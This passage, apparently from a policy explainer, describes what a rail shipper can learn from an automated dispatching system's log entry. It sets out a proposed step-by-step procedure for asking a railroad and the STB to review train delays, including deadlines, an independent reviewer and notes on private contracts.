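The shipper can learn a lot without seeing any secret numbers. Both trains fitted in the siding, so length did not decide the order. The other order would have caused 25 fewer minutes of delay at this meet, but the system rejected it because of the railroad's weights. The dispatcher had only 20 seconds to object, so the vice president who approved the settings is the better person to question.

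The reviewer can see that the two plans scored within 1.5 percent of each other, well inside the permitted margin, so the settings did not require the grain train to wait. The entry does not show whether grain should have had a weight of 3.

### How a shipper could obtain a review

A shipper can take the first step today, and the STB's Rail Customer and Public Assistance staff can already help informally with a dispute. The rest of this procedure would need an STB rule, a merger condition or the railroad's agreement.

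1. Within four days of the delay, the shipper writes to the railroad with the car numbers, place and time. It asks the railroad to keep the playback, log entry, inputs, settings and software version.
2. Within ten working days, the railroad sends the shipper's part of the log entry, or confirms in writing that it has none.
3. If the entry does not explain the delay, or the same thing keeps happening, the shipper asks the STB for a review. It includes a dated list of the waits and any sensor data.
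4. The board appoints a reviewer, who signs a confidentiality agreement, checks the fingerprints and compares the settings with those on file. The reviewer replays the decision if the records leave the cause in doubt.
5. Within 60 days, the reviewer publishes a one-page finding. It attributes the wait to a physical limit, a published priority, an unpublished setting, a human override or a cause that the records cannot establish.
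6. The railroad has 30 days to correct the problem or defend its decision in writing. The shipper can use the finding and the reply as evidence in a formal complaint.

A request for review should pause the two-year limit on damages claims. Until a rule provides for that, the shipper should put the filing deadline in its calendar and not wait for the railroad to answer.

A shipper with a private contract cannot take its dispute to the STB, but it does not need to wait for a new rule. It can ask for the log, the reviewer and the deadlines when it negotiates its next contract, while the railroad still wants its business.
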